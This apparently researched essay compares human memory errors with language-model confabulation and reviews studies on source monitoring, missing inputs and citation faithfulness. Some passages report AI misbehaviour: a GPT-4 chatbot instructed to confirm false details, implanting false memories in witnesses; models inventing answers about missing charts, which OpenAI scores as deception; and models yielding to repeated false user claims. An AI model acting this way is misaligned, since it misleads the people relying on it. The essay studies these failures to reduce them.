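Barman and colleagues asked the same model about 14,000 factual questions and counted how many sentences in a sample of Wikipedia were close in meaning to each one. The model correctly answered every question with fewer than 50 such sentences, but only 11.3% of those with more than 1,000. The researchers conclude that similar facts interfere with each other in the model's weights. That is plausible, but the evidence is indirect, and topics with many similar sentences may also be harder for other reasons, such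 as having more obscure questions.

### Exact and compressed memory in one model

Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models*, compared exact and lossy memory within each of two small hybrid models. The exact memory is a cache with an entry for each token, which the model can look up using attention. The lossy memory is a recurrent state, a fixed-size summary that the model updates as it reads.

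The researchers had each model read a text, deleted either its cache or its recurrent state, and then asked it a question. The models kept 64 to 98% of their usual accuracy at looking up specific items when they had only the cache, but their accuracy fell to zero when they had only the recurrent state.

The next test used a list of words related to sleep. With only the cache, the models correctly said that "sleep" was not on the list. With only the recurrent state, they often said that it was, though they rarely accepted unrelated words. With only the recurrent state, they also made another human error, accepting "sunlight" after a list that included "sunflower" and "moonlight". This happened mainly when both parts of the word had appeared, which suggests that the state stored the parts but not which ones belonged together.

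Deleting half of a model's memory creates a condition that never occurs in normal use, so the damage itself could cause some of these errors. As a check, Afendulev and colleagues combined the cache from one text with the recurrent state from another. In at least 99% of cases, the model gave the fact stored in the first text and answered in the language requested by the second. This supports the idea that the two forms of memory do different jobs. It gives weaker support to the finding about false memories, because the check used looked-up facts rather than the word lists.

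### When an exact record is not enough

A model can still make mistakes about text that it could reread. In another experiment, Cao and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 a list of 980 facts, each placing a made-up object in a made-up location, and asked whether each of 1,960 statements had been on the list. Half of the statements had been, and the rest combined an object from one fact with a location from another. Each object or location appeared in 1 to 20 facts.

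When each object and location appeared in only one fact, GPT-4.1 accepted 16.9% of the false combinations. When each appeared in 20 facts, it accepted 52.5%. It recognised at least 97% of the true facts in both cases, so it had not lost them. The false combinations seem to have become more convincing because their parts were familiar. The model also accepted more false combinations as the test went on and the context got longer, from 12.7% in the first 280 questions to 64.9% in the last 280.

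People also make this mistake. In a 1983 experiment by Lynne Reder and Brian Ross, false alarms rose from 9% to 22% as the number of associations went from one to four. For someone checking a model's report on a long document, a swapped detail is therefore a more realistic worry than an invented one like "sleep". A report on fifty contracts might pair a real client's name with another client's deadline.

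Smaller models can fail more abruptly. Barman and colleagues found that a model with 7 billion weights retrieved facts from its context almost perfectly with fewer than 100 competing facts but almost never with more than 200. GPT-4.1 showed no such collapse with 980 facts, so the limit varies between models.

### Retelling a text many times

Bartlett's chains of retellings are easy to copy with language models. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (Perez, Kovač and colleagues, 2024), six models passed 20 texts through chains of 50 steps. Each chain used one instruction, which was to rephrase the text, take inspiration from it or continue it. The researchers measured how toxic, positive, difficult and long the text was at each step.

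To describe the drift, they fitted a line to the values at the start and end of the chains:

final value = *a* + *s* × starting value

If *s* is between 0 and 1, repeating the process pulls every text towards the value *a* / (1 − *s*), which Perez and colleagues call an attractor. They define its strength as 1 − *s*. Suppose *a* is 600 characters and *s* is 0.4. A text of 500 characters grows to 800 after one chain, and a text of 2,000 shrinks to 1,400. With more chains, both approach 1,000 characters.

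Toxicity had the strongest attractor, close to zero. The attractor for length depended on the model, and texts tended to get shorter with GPT-3.5 and longer with GPT-4o mini. The attractors were weakest when models were told to rephrase the text and strongest when they were told to continue it. But these measures are weak evidence of whether the facts survived, since a text can keep its length and tone while every name in it changes.

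*LLM as a Broken Telephone* (Mohamed, Geng and colleagues, 2025) checked whether facts survived when models translated English texts into another language and back, up to 100 times. One news item was about a lorry driver who was fined after his load of slabs fell off on a bend and wrote off a passing car worth £50,000. Llama 3.1 8B translated it into Thai and back. After ten rounds, a bus in the story had been fined $50,000 because a large rock fell off it. After 50 rounds, the bus was receiving $50,000 in compensation, and there had been an explosion. By the end, a small car received the compensation.

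On news articles, the same model lost facts more than four times as fast when translating through Thai as through French. When two or three models took turns and used several languages, under 8% of the statements still matched the original after ten rounds. Stricter instructions and a temperature close to zero both reduced the loss of accuracy. At the low temperature, the text became slightly less accurate in the first two rounds and then stayed about the same. These were small models with 7 to 9 billion weights, and stronger ones would probably translate better.

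A newer model mostly left details out. Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, passed a 195-word news article through 100 steps of Gemini 3.0 Flash and repeated the chain 100 times. On average, 8.8 of the article's 26 details survived, and most of the loss happened in the first 20 steps. The city's name always survived, but quotations, percentages and hedges such as "likely to increase" usually disappeared within a few steps. The final texts were only about 50 words long, which shows that the model deleted details without replacing them.

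Part of this loss comes from the instruction to share "the important parts" of the message. A model that drops a percentage is arguably doing what it was told. What it drops still matters for faithful reporting, because readers need the hedges and attributions to judge how well supported a claim is.

In another experiment, Ghafouri and Ferrara wrote ten versions of a text about artificial sweeteners, from very tentative to absolutely certain. On a 0-to-10 scale of certainty, the versions began between 2.4 and 7.2, and all were near 4.4 by the end of their chains. The models made tentative claims firmer and toned down extreme ones, so a reader could learn little from the final wording about how certain the original had been. People who read texts from the end of the chains found them more credible and polished than the originals, but remembered fewer facts.

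Instructions can also make a transmission chain look more reliable. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) re-examines a study in which 15 models, told to be as accurate as possible, passed on a message with little distortion. The paper repeats the experiment without that instruction, and again with the opposite one, and attributes the original accuracy to the prompt.

When people retell a text in a chain, it drifts towards what they expect. *Evaluating Models of Robust Word Recognition with Serial Reproduction* (2021) uses this as a research method, having sentences retold until they reflect the listeners' expectations. Chains of models likewise drift towards what a model tends to write, but for a different reason. Bartlett's participants wrote from memory, whereas each model in these chains had the previous version in its input and changed it while rewriting. Methods that help people remember would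 not fix this. A better remedy is to give every model in the chain the original text, so that it doesn't have to rely on the previous version.

### Two clinical types of confabulation

*The Character of Confabulation*, an abstract for the machine learning conference ICML 2026, uses a clinical distinction rather than one from laboratory memory research. The distinction, between spontaneous and provoked confabulation, comes from Kopelman's 1987 study of patients with Korsakoff syndrome and Alzheimer's disease. In the abstract's terms, spontaneous confabulation is confident, elaborate and coherent, while provoked confabulation is a shorter wrong answer to a direct question.

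The abstract describes three measures of this: how concentrated the model's probabilities were on particular tokens (a sign of confidence), how much the answer elaborated, and how far the model's stated confidence was from its actual accuracy. An automatic procedure used these to sort 200 answers to trivia questions into six categories. On 50 answers that a person had also labelled, its agreement with the person's labels was 0.71, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

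With reasoning off, the model refused 69% of the questions and got 3% right. With reasoning on, it answered every question and got 17% right, but confabulated on 66%. The procedure classed 29% of the answers as spontaneous confabulation and 37% as provoked. Measuring only accuracy would show an improvement but miss the large increase in invented answers.

All 200 answers came from one very small model with 1.5 billion weights, so the percentages may not apply to any other. The labels are also questionable, because a question prompted every answer and clinicians would therefore count all the invented ones as provoked. The procedure separates long, confident inventions from short ones, which could be useful but doesn't show that models have the two conditions seen in patients. *Borrowing Carefully* (Vannacci, 2026), a letter in the journal *NEJM AI*, proposes dividing confabulation into ordinary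 and delusional types instead.

### What the differences mean for borrowing a remedy

Some human memory errors appear in models, especially when the model relies on compressed information or has to distinguish many similar facts. But models differ from human witnesses in ways that can make a remedy that works for people useless, or make a better one possible. For example, a witness may remember the room where they heard something, while a model's training does not normally store where a fact came from.

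| Difference | What it means for a human remedy |
|---|---|
| **No episode of learning.** A person can often recall when and where they learned a fact. A model answering from its weights usually has no such record. | Asking the model to think back to the occasion may produce a second invention. It is safer to supply documents and check the answer against them. |
| **Exact context.** A person's memory of a document fades. A model can reread the words for as long as they stay in its context. | Remedies for forgetting, such as interviewing a witness quickly, are unnecessary here. The model can quote the relevant passage, and a checker should look for details swapped between similar items. |
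| **Resampling.** A witness remembers earlier answers, and repeated questions may change the memory. A model can start each attempt with a fresh context. | Repeated questioning is risky with a witness but a cheap test for a model. Agreement is still weak evidence, because the same weights produce every answer. |
| **Retraining.** An interviewer can change only the questions. A developer can also change the model's weights. | A rule that helps witnesses, such as leaving out doubtful details, can become part of training. The developer then has to check that the model hasn't learned to withhold things it knows. |
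| **No embarrassment.** A witness may guess to avoid looking ignorant or to please the interviewer. A model's guesses come from its training and instructions. | Building rapport has no obvious purpose. Permission to say "I don't know" may still work as an instruction, and developers can stop rewarding guesses. |

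## Asking questions without forcing an invented answer

If a question assumes something that never happened, or the interviewer insists on a reply, even a careful witness may guess. Psychologists have measured the errors such questions cause and designed interviews to limit them. Language models face similar questions when a user's request rests on a mistake, a file fails to upload, or a form requires a value that the document doesn't contain.

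### Questions that plant a detail

The misinformation effect occurs when people receive false information after an event and later report it as something they witnessed. *External and internal influences yield similar memory effects* (Otgaar, Mangiulli and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual experiment. Participants watch an event, such as a burglary in which the thief takes money. They then read an account with a false detail, such as the thief taking jewellery, and many report that detail in a later memory test.

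The false detail can also come in a question. In 1978 Elizabeth Loftus, David Miller and Helen Burns showed people slides of a red car at a junction, then asked a question that mentioned either the road sign in the slides or a different one. Later the participants were shown a pair of slides and had to pick the one they had seen before. Of those whose question mentioned the correct sign, 75% chose correctly, compared with 41% of those whose question mentioned the wrong one, which is below the 50% expected from guessing.

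Loftus also worked on a recent version with an AI interviewer. In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) showed 200 people a silent video of an armed robbery and divided them into four equal groups. One group took the memory test without any questioning. Another filled in a questionnaire of 25 yes-or-no questions, five of them misleading. One of the misleading questions asked about a security camera in front of the store "where the robbers dropped off the car", although the robbers had come on foot. A third group got the same questions from a chatbot with a fixed script.

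The last group answered questions from a chatbot that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 and commented on each answer. The researchers had instructed it to confirm the false details and to tell anyone who disputed one that the evidence was against them. When one participant doubted that any robber had a tattoo, the chatbot replied that this did not match its records, and the participant later reported seeing a tattoo.

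| Questioning before the memory test | False details accepted the same day | After one week |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Written questionnaire | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Chatbot with a fixed script | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| Chatbot that commented on answers | 36.4% | 36.8% |

The percentages are shares of the five false details, averaged over each group, although the paper sometimes presents the 36.4% as a share of people. Misleading questions alone doubled the rate, and the chatbot's comments raised it further. At first, the rate with the commenting chatbot was more than three times the rate with no questioning, but after a week it was less than twice as high. The first memory test may have caused some of this narrowing, because its questions mentioned the false details to people who had not heard them before.

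Chan and colleagues also report that the commenting chatbot roughly doubled people's confidence in their false memories, from 0.475 to 1.02 on a scale from 0 to 3. This overstates the effect on confidence, because the measure mixes how sure people were with how many of them the questioning had misled. Any accepted false detail scored at least 1, so an average of 0.475 must include zeros for people who accepted none.

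The experiment shows what a chatbot can do when someone has told it to reinforce mistakes. An ordinary chatbot has no such instruction, but one that tends to agree with its users could have some of the same effect.

### Making a witness invent something

Sometimes the interviewer supplies no false detail but insists on an answer. Maria Zaragoza and her colleagues have studied this since the 1990s under the names forced confabulation and forced fabrication. In the first experiments, children and adults watched a film clip and then answered questions, some about things that had not happened. An interviewer might ask, for example, what a character stole when nobody had stolen anything. One group had to answer every question, guessing if necessary, while the other was told to answer only when sure. A week later, people in the first group claimed to have seen in the film some of the things they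 had made up.

In a 2001 experiment, *Interviewing Witnesses*, Zaragoza and colleagues added feedback by having the interviewer tell witnesses that some of their forced guesses were correct and reply neutrally to others. Confirmation made witnesses more likely to remember the invented details as real, and more confident about them. The commenting chatbot had a similar effect on the details it praised.

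Quentin Chrobak and Zaragoza went further in 2008 by making people invent whole events. Participants watched part of a film and, two days later, had to answer questions about episodes that were not in it. They objected strongly, and a week after the film few of them mistook their inventions for memories. After eight weeks, however, they reported the invented events nearly 50% of the time. Some of these people had correctly rejected the same events at one week. They apparently remembered the story but had forgotten that they made it up, which is a failure of source monitoring.

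A forced guess therefore does more harm than one wrong answer, because it can also spoil the witness's later testimony. A model doesn't carry an invented answer into a new conversation, but within the same conversation the answer stays in the context and looks like any other text. If a model guesses a contract's value in one step and writes a risk assessment in the next, it may treat its guess as a fact from the contract. Anyone who later reads the guess in a database can make the same mistake.

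### Interviews that allow gaps

The best-known alternative is the cognitive interview, which the psychologists Ronald Fisher and Edward Geiselman developed in the 1980s for police work. Its later form runs roughly as follows:

1. The interviewer puts the witness at ease, asks them to do most of the talking, and tells them not to guess.
2. The witness mentally returns to the scene, including what they could see and hear and how they felt.
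3. The witness tells the whole story without interruption and includes details that seem trivial or incomplete.
4. The interviewer asks open questions about things the witness has already mentioned.
5. The witness goes through the event again in a different order, or from another person's position.
6. The interviewer reviews the account with the witness, who can correct it.

In 1999 Günter Köhnken and colleagues combined 42 studies of the cognitive interview, with nearly 2,500 interviewees. Compared with a standard interview, it increased the number of correct details by 0.87 standard deviations, a large effect, and the number of incorrect details by 0.28. The share of reported details that were correct was similar, at 85% for the cognitive interview and 82% for the standard one. So the method mainly helps witnesses report more of what they know, and does much less to make each detail more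 trustworthy.

Allowing people to give no answer reduces invention more directly. Roy Malpass and Patricia Devine tested this in 1981 with students who had seen a staged act of vandalism and then viewed a lineup. When the vandal was absent but the instructions implied that he was there, 78% of the students picked an innocent man. That fell to 33% when the instructions said that he might not be there and let students answer that he wasn't. But in a 2005 re-analysis of lineup experiments, Steven Clark found that such neutral instructions also led to somewhat fewer correct identifications.

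Mentally returning to the scene is not useful with a model, but the other steps are easier to adapt. A user can ask for an open-ended summary of a document before asking about particular points, avoid mentioning details that the document may not contain, and tell the model that "I don't know" is an acceptable answer.

### Questions that assume something false

The question about the robbers' car assumes that there was a car and that it stopped in front of the store. A witness who answers "yes" about the camera has accepted both assumptions. An interviewer could avoid this by asking how the robbers arrived, then asking about cameras separately. Similarly, "What does the contract say about the liability cap?" assumes that there is a cap. A user can avoid that assumption by asking, "Does the contract limit liability? If it does, quote the clause."

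Models often try to answer questions that are badly posed, lack necessary information or have no answer. AbstentionBench is a collection of such questions, which a model should decline. According to the system card, or safety test report, that OpenAI published with GPT-5 in August 2025, GPT-5 with reasoning declined 53% of these questions and the older o3 declined 44%.

In an earlier experiment, described in *Large Language Models are Null-Shot Learners*, Taveekitworachai, Abdullah and Thawonmas (2024) told models to use the "Examples" section of a prompt that had no such section. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini Pro sometimes honestly pointed out that it was missing. In other cases, the false instruction often improved scores. GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy on one set of arithmetic problems was about a third higher than normal. The instruction would look successful on an ordinary test that counts only correct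 answers, even if the model's reply implied that it had consulted the missing examples.

### Images and files that never arrived

A request with a missing input also has a false premise, because "summarise the attached report" assumes that a report is attached. Hetzscholdt's *AI assistants often write confident analyses of documents they never received*, an October 2026 essay written by Anthropic's Claude, lists common causes. A scanned PDF may contain no readable text, a link may lead to a login page, or software may cut a long file short. The model often gets no error message, only the user's request and perhaps a file name, both of which suggest what a typical report of that kind would contain.

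The essay also repeats a widely quoted figure from OpenAI's announcement of GPT-5. OpenAI removed every chart from CharXiv, a collection of questions about charts from scientific papers, and reported that o3 still gave confident answers about the missing images 86.7% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5. The system card rounds these results to 0.87 and 0.09 and labels them as rates of deceptive responses. In the terms used here, most of these answers are confabulation, since the test does not show any intent to deceive.

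OpenAI trained GPT-5 on tasks similar to this test. It removed important content from some requests, disabled tools in others, and rewarded the model for admitting that it could not do the task. The low rate shows that a model can learn this behaviour, but it is weaker evidence that the model would notice other kinds of missing information.

The next results were much worse. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published that December with GPT-5.2, splits the missing-image test in two. Some prompts had strict output requirements, such as "Only output an integer", and others left the model freer. Lower is better throughout this table:

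| Model | Missing image, strict format | Missing image, lenient format | Broken browsing tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 87% (formats combined) | | 61% |
| GPT-5 | 9% (formats combined) | | 11% |
| GPT-5.1 | 34.3% | 34.1% | 9.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.8% | 54% | 9.1% |

The two documents may not have used identical prompts, so the rise from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 could partly reflect a change in the test. The comparison between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 is more reliable because both results come from the later document. A strict format raised GPT-5.2's failure rate by about 35 percentage points but made no difference to GPT-5.1's. OpenAI attributes this to GPT-5.2 prioritizing the format over declining to answer when the two conflicted. The lenient failure rate also rose, from 34.1% for GPT-5.1 to 54% for GPT-5.2, so the format explains only part of the increase.

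GPT-5.2 did worse than GPT-5.1 on this test, inventing readings from a missing chart most of the time when the prompt insisted on a number. It did better in general use. In conversations representative of ordinary ChatGPT traffic, OpenAI's monitors judged 1.6% of its responses deceptive, compared with 7.7% for GPT-5.1. The general figure alone would not lead someone to expect the test result.

Later results are also mixed. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) reports that, on health questions, GPT-5.4 asked for much less context than GPT-5.2 and was worse at seeking it when information might be missing. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that the rate of invented facts in ordinary conversations appeared to rise, though OpenAI suspected that removing personal details from the conversations had caused false alarms.

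The newest comparison, in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), is more encouraging. It gives models a task that needs web search but makes the search tool unavailable. A model fails if its final message does not acknowledge the problem. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol failed ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra, and in an updated version of the test nearly 16 times as often as GPT-6 Sol. OpenAI ran these tests without the standard instructions that discourage such behaviour in its own products, so the improvement came from the models themselves. However, a good score on this test does not guarantee a good score on one with missing attachments, because a broken tool usually returns an error, whereas a missing attachment may give no sign that anything is wrong.

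Developers can prevent some of these failures without changing the model. Before sending a request, their software can count the pages and characters it extracted from a file. If it extracted three words from a 60-page report, it should stop and tell the user. If it extracted only the first 40 pages, it should add that to the context so the model can account for it.

### Pressure over several turns

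A user who keeps arguing with a model can lead it to affirm something false. In research reported in University of Arizona News' *Study*, researchers repeated false statements to seven models during long conversations. GPT-3.5 was the most likely to eventually affirm them, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet the least likely. All seven were more vulnerable on obscure topics, where a model presumably has less stored knowledge that contradicts the user's claim. Some switched back and forth between accepting and rejecting the same statement.

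These models date from 2025 or earlier, so the ranking is of little use for choosing one now. DeepSeek-R1 was scored as the most persuadable model mainly because it tended to reply sarcastically, and the researchers could not interpret those replies reliably.

Four of the models corrected their errors every time they got a second chance. A model that changes its answer whenever a user objects would do the same, but it would also abandon its correct answers. A fair test has to challenge right and wrong answers equally often and compare how many of each the model changes.

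A checker can test whether pressure changed a model's answer by asking a neutral version of the question in a new conversation, without the user's claims. If the model agreed with a claim only after the user repeated it, and answers differently in the new conversation, the pressure probably caused the agreement. The checker should still include any document or argument the user supplied, because changing an answer in response to evidence is reasonable.

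### Rewriting a form

People increasingly use models to copy facts from documents into forms, where a program reads the result and expects a value in every field. Suppose a company wants three facts from each of its supplier contracts, and its prompt reads:

> Fill in every field. Start date: YYYY-MM-DD. Notice period in days: integer. Liability cap in pounds: integer.

One contract starts on 1 March 2026 and allows either side to leave with ninety days' written notice, but it doesn't mention a liability cap. The model might return 2026-03-01, 90 and 1000000 for the start date, notice period and cap. The last number is a plausible reconstruction, because many contracts have a cap of about that size, and nothing in the output distinguishes it from the two real values. The error is partly due to the form, since any integer the model could enter would be false, including 0, which would mean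 that the supplier is liable for nothing.

The company could rewrite the prompt like this:

> For each field, first copy the exact words in the document that state the fact. Then give a status: "stated", "not stated", "unreadable" or "in a document I don't have". Give a value only if the status is "stated". Leaving a value blank is a correct answer when the document does not state it.

For the same contract, a faithful answer is now possible:

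| Field | Quotation | Status | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | "shall commence on 1 March 2026" | stated | 2026-03-01 |
| Notice period | "ninety days' written notice" | stated | 90 |
| Liability cap | (blank) | not stated | (blank) |

The quotation comes first so that the supporting words are already in the context when the model writes the value. If the model wrote the value first, it might look for words to justify a guess. Separate statuses preserve differences that a plain "I don't know" would hide. For example, a contract that limits liability "to the amount in Schedule 3" does have a cap, and if the schedule is missing, somebody needs to find it.

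Requiring a quotation for each field is a written version of asking witnesses to name the source of each detail. It also lets a program catch invented quotations by searching the contract for the exact words and sending the field to a person if they do not appear. The program will not catch a genuine quotation that supports something else. For example, if the contract requires the supplier to carry insurance of £1,000,000, the model could quote that sentence and enter the amount as the liability cap. Somebody still has to read the quotations for the most important fields.

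A blank needs checking too, because the model may have overlooked the clause. When the model leaves the liability cap blank, the program can search that contract for words such as "liability" and "shall not exceed", and a person can read the passages it finds.

### The cost in refusals

A form that allows blanks will produce some where the document does contain the answer. Suppose the company tests both prompts on 1,000 fields, of which 900 have an answer in the contract and 100 do not. With the old prompt, the model invents values for 70 of the 100. With the new one, it invents only 10 but marks 36 of the 900 real answers as "not stated". The company has avoided 60 inventions but lost 36 facts. Whether that is a good exchange depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does, which is the basis of the decision rule for withholding. If the company had tested only documents with missing facts,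 it would not have discovered the 36 lost answers.

Although the numbers in this example are invented, Nguyen and colleagues met the same trade-off when they strengthened the parts of a model that favour abstaining. Taveekitworachai and colleagues saw a more extreme case in Gemini Pro. Its score on a set of trivia questions fell by 64% relative to its normal level when the prompt mentioned the nonexistent examples. They attribute the drop to refusals, although the questions were answerable without any examples.

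People can also make this mistake. Otgaar and colleagues describe experiments in which adults watched a video of a kidnapping and then heard suggestions that some of its details had not occurred. One suggestion had no clear effect, but repeated suggestions led people to leave those details out. Repeatedly warning a model about missing information might likewise encourage it to report gaps that aren't there, though this would need testing. Stating clearly, once, that blanks are acceptable is a sensible starting point.

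A model that leaves more questions unanswered can make far fewer errors and still give nearly as many correct answers. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, OpenAI found that the small reasoning version of GPT-5 answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, leaving about half unanswered. The older o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly. These are two different models, so the figures do not isolate the effect of declining more often.

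Some refusals are avoidable because the missing item doesn't affect the answer. Gemini Pro could have pointed out that the prompt contained no examples and then answered the trivia question from parametric memory. A user can prompt the model to name anything that is missing, answer whatever doesn't depend on it, and leave the rest blank.

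## Checking where a statement came from

A model that fills in the rewritten contract form has to quote the words behind each value. A matching quotation shows that the contract supports the value, but the model may have got the value from somewhere else. It could have chosen 90 days because that is a common notice period, then found a clause that matched. A model that works this way is right only when its guesses match the document, and it gives no warning when they don't.

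### How people infer a source

Nothing in a memory labels it as seen, heard or imagined. According to the framework that Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay (1993) set out in *Source Monitoring*, people infer the source from what the memory contains. Garrison, Bond and colleagues (2017) list the main cues in *Monitoring what is real*:

- **Perceptual detail**, such as a colour or the pitch of a voice.
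- **Context**, meaning where and when something happened.
- **Meaning and emotion.**
- **Traces of thinking**, such as the effort of working something out.

Memories of real events tend to have more perceptual detail and context, while memories of imagined ones have more traces of thinking. Someone who remembers the sound of a news story but no pictures will probably conclude that they heard it on the radio. Reality monitoring is the part of this process that separates what a person perceived from what they generated themselves.

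Most of these judgments are quick, and people hardly notice making them. Others are slow and deliberate, as when someone doubts a memory of a journey until they find the train ticket.

Both kinds of judgment can fail, because a cue that is typical of one source can also come from another. In a 1988 experiment, people who imagined words in another speaker's voice were more likely to claim later that the speaker had said them than people who imagined the words in their own voice. The words imagined in the speaker's voice had the kind of detail that normally indicates a real sound.

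Garrison and colleagues tested 45 adults with familiar pairs such as "Laurel and Hardy". Participants sometimes saw or heard both words and sometimes had to supply the second word themselves, and then said the pair aloud or silently. In the test, they got the first word and decided whether they had perceived the second, imagined it, or never met the pair. They recognised 89.8% of the pairs they had completed themselves and 82.8% of the others. But when they confused the two sources, they more often took an imagined word for a perceived one than the reverse, which shows that people can remember something well and still be wrong about where it came from.

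This bias may arise because people expect to remember having thought of something, so when they don't remember the effort, they conclude that it came from an outside source. Speaking the pair aloud made their judgments more accurate, probably because it left extra cues.

### Asking witnesses to name the source

In 1989 Stephen Lindsay and Marcia Johnson tested whether asking a different question could protect people from misleading information. *And That's the Way It Was?* (Nuest, 1993), a master's thesis, describes their experiments and repeats one of them. Participants looked at a picture and then read a text about it. For half of them, the text mentioned objects that were not in the picture.

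Participants then took a surprise memory test. Some answered yes or no to whether each object had been in the picture. The rest chose between "picture", "text", "both" and "neither" for each object. On the yes-or-no test, people who had read the misleading text often claimed that its objects had been in the picture. The misleading text had no such effect on the four-choice test.

The yes-or-no group may have known that they had only read about an object but answered "yes" anyway because they believed the text was accurate. The source options may also have worked as a warning that some objects appeared only in the text. Warnings alone help, even just before the test, according to *Misinformation resistance in memory reports of one instance of a repeated event*. Lindsay and Johnson therefore ran a second experiment in which they asked the yes-or-no group what they remembered *seeing* and removed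 the hint from the source instructions. They got the same result.

Nuest added a one-week delay, and the source test still prevented the error. In *Source Memory and Eyewitness Suggestibility in Older Adults*, a study of 128 people, the misleading text again affected answers on a yes-or-no test but not on a source test. This is probably because an object from the text feels familiar, which is enough for a quick "yes". Choosing between sources makes people consider why it feels familiar.

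The method depends on people still having cues to consider. After eight weeks, many witnesses in the forced-fabrication experiments apparently had too few cues left. Vivid imagination can also produce misleading cues. In Nuest's study, people who scored high on a test of mental imagery remembered the picture better but were more open to the false suggestions. Asking witnesses about sources also can't bring back details of the original event that they have lost.

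Young children find these judgments hard, though the way the question is asked can help them. Earhart and Roberts (2014), in *The role of executive function in children's source monitoring*, tested 263 children who had watched a science demonstration and heard a story. Four- to six-year-olds were more accurate when they considered both sources together than when they considered them one at a time. Seven- and eight-year-olds did equally well either way. This is a reason to present all the possible sources together, as Lindsay and Johnson did.

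### Whether models recognise their own words

A language model could in principle do better than people at this, because the conversation in its context shows who wrote each message. Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026) tested this in *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, using word pairs much like those of Garrison and colleagues. They either gave a model a complete pair and had it copy the second word, or gave it only the first word and had it supply the second. The model then judged whether the second word was external or its own and rated its confidence from 1 to 6.

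They used six models. Four were versions of Google's Gemma 3, with 12 or 27 billion weights, each size in a standard form and a form trained to run at lower numerical precision. The other two were Meta's Llama 3.3, with 70 billion weights, and Llama 4, which is larger but uses only some of its weights for each token.

In the first experiment, the models were asked where words came from in the same turn or within a few turns. All six correctly identified every word they had generated, but they were less reliable with words supplied to them. On supplied words, Llama 3.3 scored 94.4% in one turn and 100% when the steps were in separate turns, while the standard 12-billion-parameter Gemma scored 47.9% with separate turns. The models tended to answer "my own", which makes their perfect scores on generated words less impressive.

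Many of the errors began earlier, when a model wrote a different word instead of copying the supplied one. The small Gemma did this in 63.2% of single-turn trials. In such cases, "my own" arguably describes the model's word correctly. When models copied the word correctly, most of them nearly always named the right source.

The second experiment added a delay. A model worked through 10 or 20 pairs, and only then did the researchers ask about the source of each word. In half of the conversations, a message after each answer told the model whether it had been right. The researchers ran 4,800 conversations, with these average results:

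| After the delay | Supplied words identified | Own words identified | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 76.3% | 38.5% | 57.4% |
| Feedback | 56.5% | 56.7% | 56.6% |

Without feedback, the models scored below the 50% expected from guessing on their own words, mostly because they now tended to answer "supplied". They gave that answer about 69% of the time, although only half of the words were supplied. People tend to err in the same direction, but the models could hardly tell supplied words from their own. Feedback removed this tendency without improving average accuracy.

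The averages hide large differences between models. Ranjan and colleagues measured how well each model separated the two kinds of word, whatever its lean, with a statistic called *d*′:

*d*′ = *z*(share of own words called "own") − *z*(share of supplied words called "own")

Here *z* converts a share into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. A *d*′ of 0 means the model cannot tell the sources apart, and a *d*′ of 2 corresponds to about 84% correct for a model with no lean toward either answer. Without feedback, most of the models were near 0. Llama 3.3 scored 2.01 in the shorter conversations, and feedback raised this to 2.28. The small standard Gemma fell to −0.95 with feedback, so it called supplied words its own more often than words it had generated.

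After the delay, the models' confidence was almost useless for telling correct judgments from wrong ones. On the six-point scale, their confidence in correct judgments was only about 0.06 points higher than in wrong ones without feedback, and 0.06 points lower with feedback. In Llama 3.3, feedback improved accuracy in the shorter conversations but made confidence misleading. In a random pair of one correct and one wrong judgment, the correct one had the higher confidence only about 34% of the time. This was partly because the model's confidence differed between the two kinds of word. Among the supplied words alone, its confidence was a better guide.

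Feedback also made models more likely to miscopy the supplied words, especially in longer conversations. But after a delay, miscopying no longer explained most of the errors. Without feedback, models identified only 79.1% of the supplied words they had copied correctly, and with feedback only 53.4%.

The poor results after a delay are surprising, since a model that can reread the conversation should be able to look up the answer. Ranjan and colleagues left the context length at their software's default. If the longer conversations exceeded it, the earliest pairs would have been missing, and the models would have been guessing. The six models are also small or fairly old by late 2026, so the exact percentages are weak evidence about the strongest current ones.

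It is safer for developers to use a separate program to check where a statement came from. A chat log records who wrote each message, so the program can search the log for a disputed statement and report where it first appeared. Agents that save notes and later rely on them need the same kind of record, because a note may contain the model's own guess.

### Citations chosen after the answer

Many chatbots and search tools now attach a citation to each sentence. A citation is correct if the cited passage supports the sentence. It is faithful if the passage also influenced what the model wrote. If a model writes an answer and then attaches a passage that happens to agree, the citation is correct but not faithful. Jonas Wallat and colleagues named this post-rationalisation in 2025.

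In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) had a model answer questions from five passages. They then copied four words from one sentence of its answer into a passage that the sentence had not cited, and asked again. In one case, the model had correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. After the researchers added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited that summary, even though the article about Ledger was still available.

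The planted words moved about one citation in 7 on two sets of questions based on Wikipedia, one in 11 on a third, and one in 34 on questions based on web pages. The altered passage did contain part of the answer, so Khan and Bhuyan go a little too far in calling the moved citations unfaithful. The test does show that matching words can be enough to get a passage cited, even when the rest of it is about something else.

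Their study also shows why such tests need a control. When the researchers planted the words in a passage that the answer already cited for a different sentence, the new answer cited that passage 79 to 90% of the time. The answer cited the unaltered passages 100% of the time, because the researchers had selected them for that reason, so the high rate after planting is not evidence of a large effect.

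Three other models in the study were trained further from the same base model, with rewards for correct final answers. Two of them moved their citations about as often as the base model, and one slightly more often. The study could have detected a change of about seven percentage points. Rewarding correct answers evidently did not make citations much more faithful, which makes sense because a model gets that reward whichever passage it cites.

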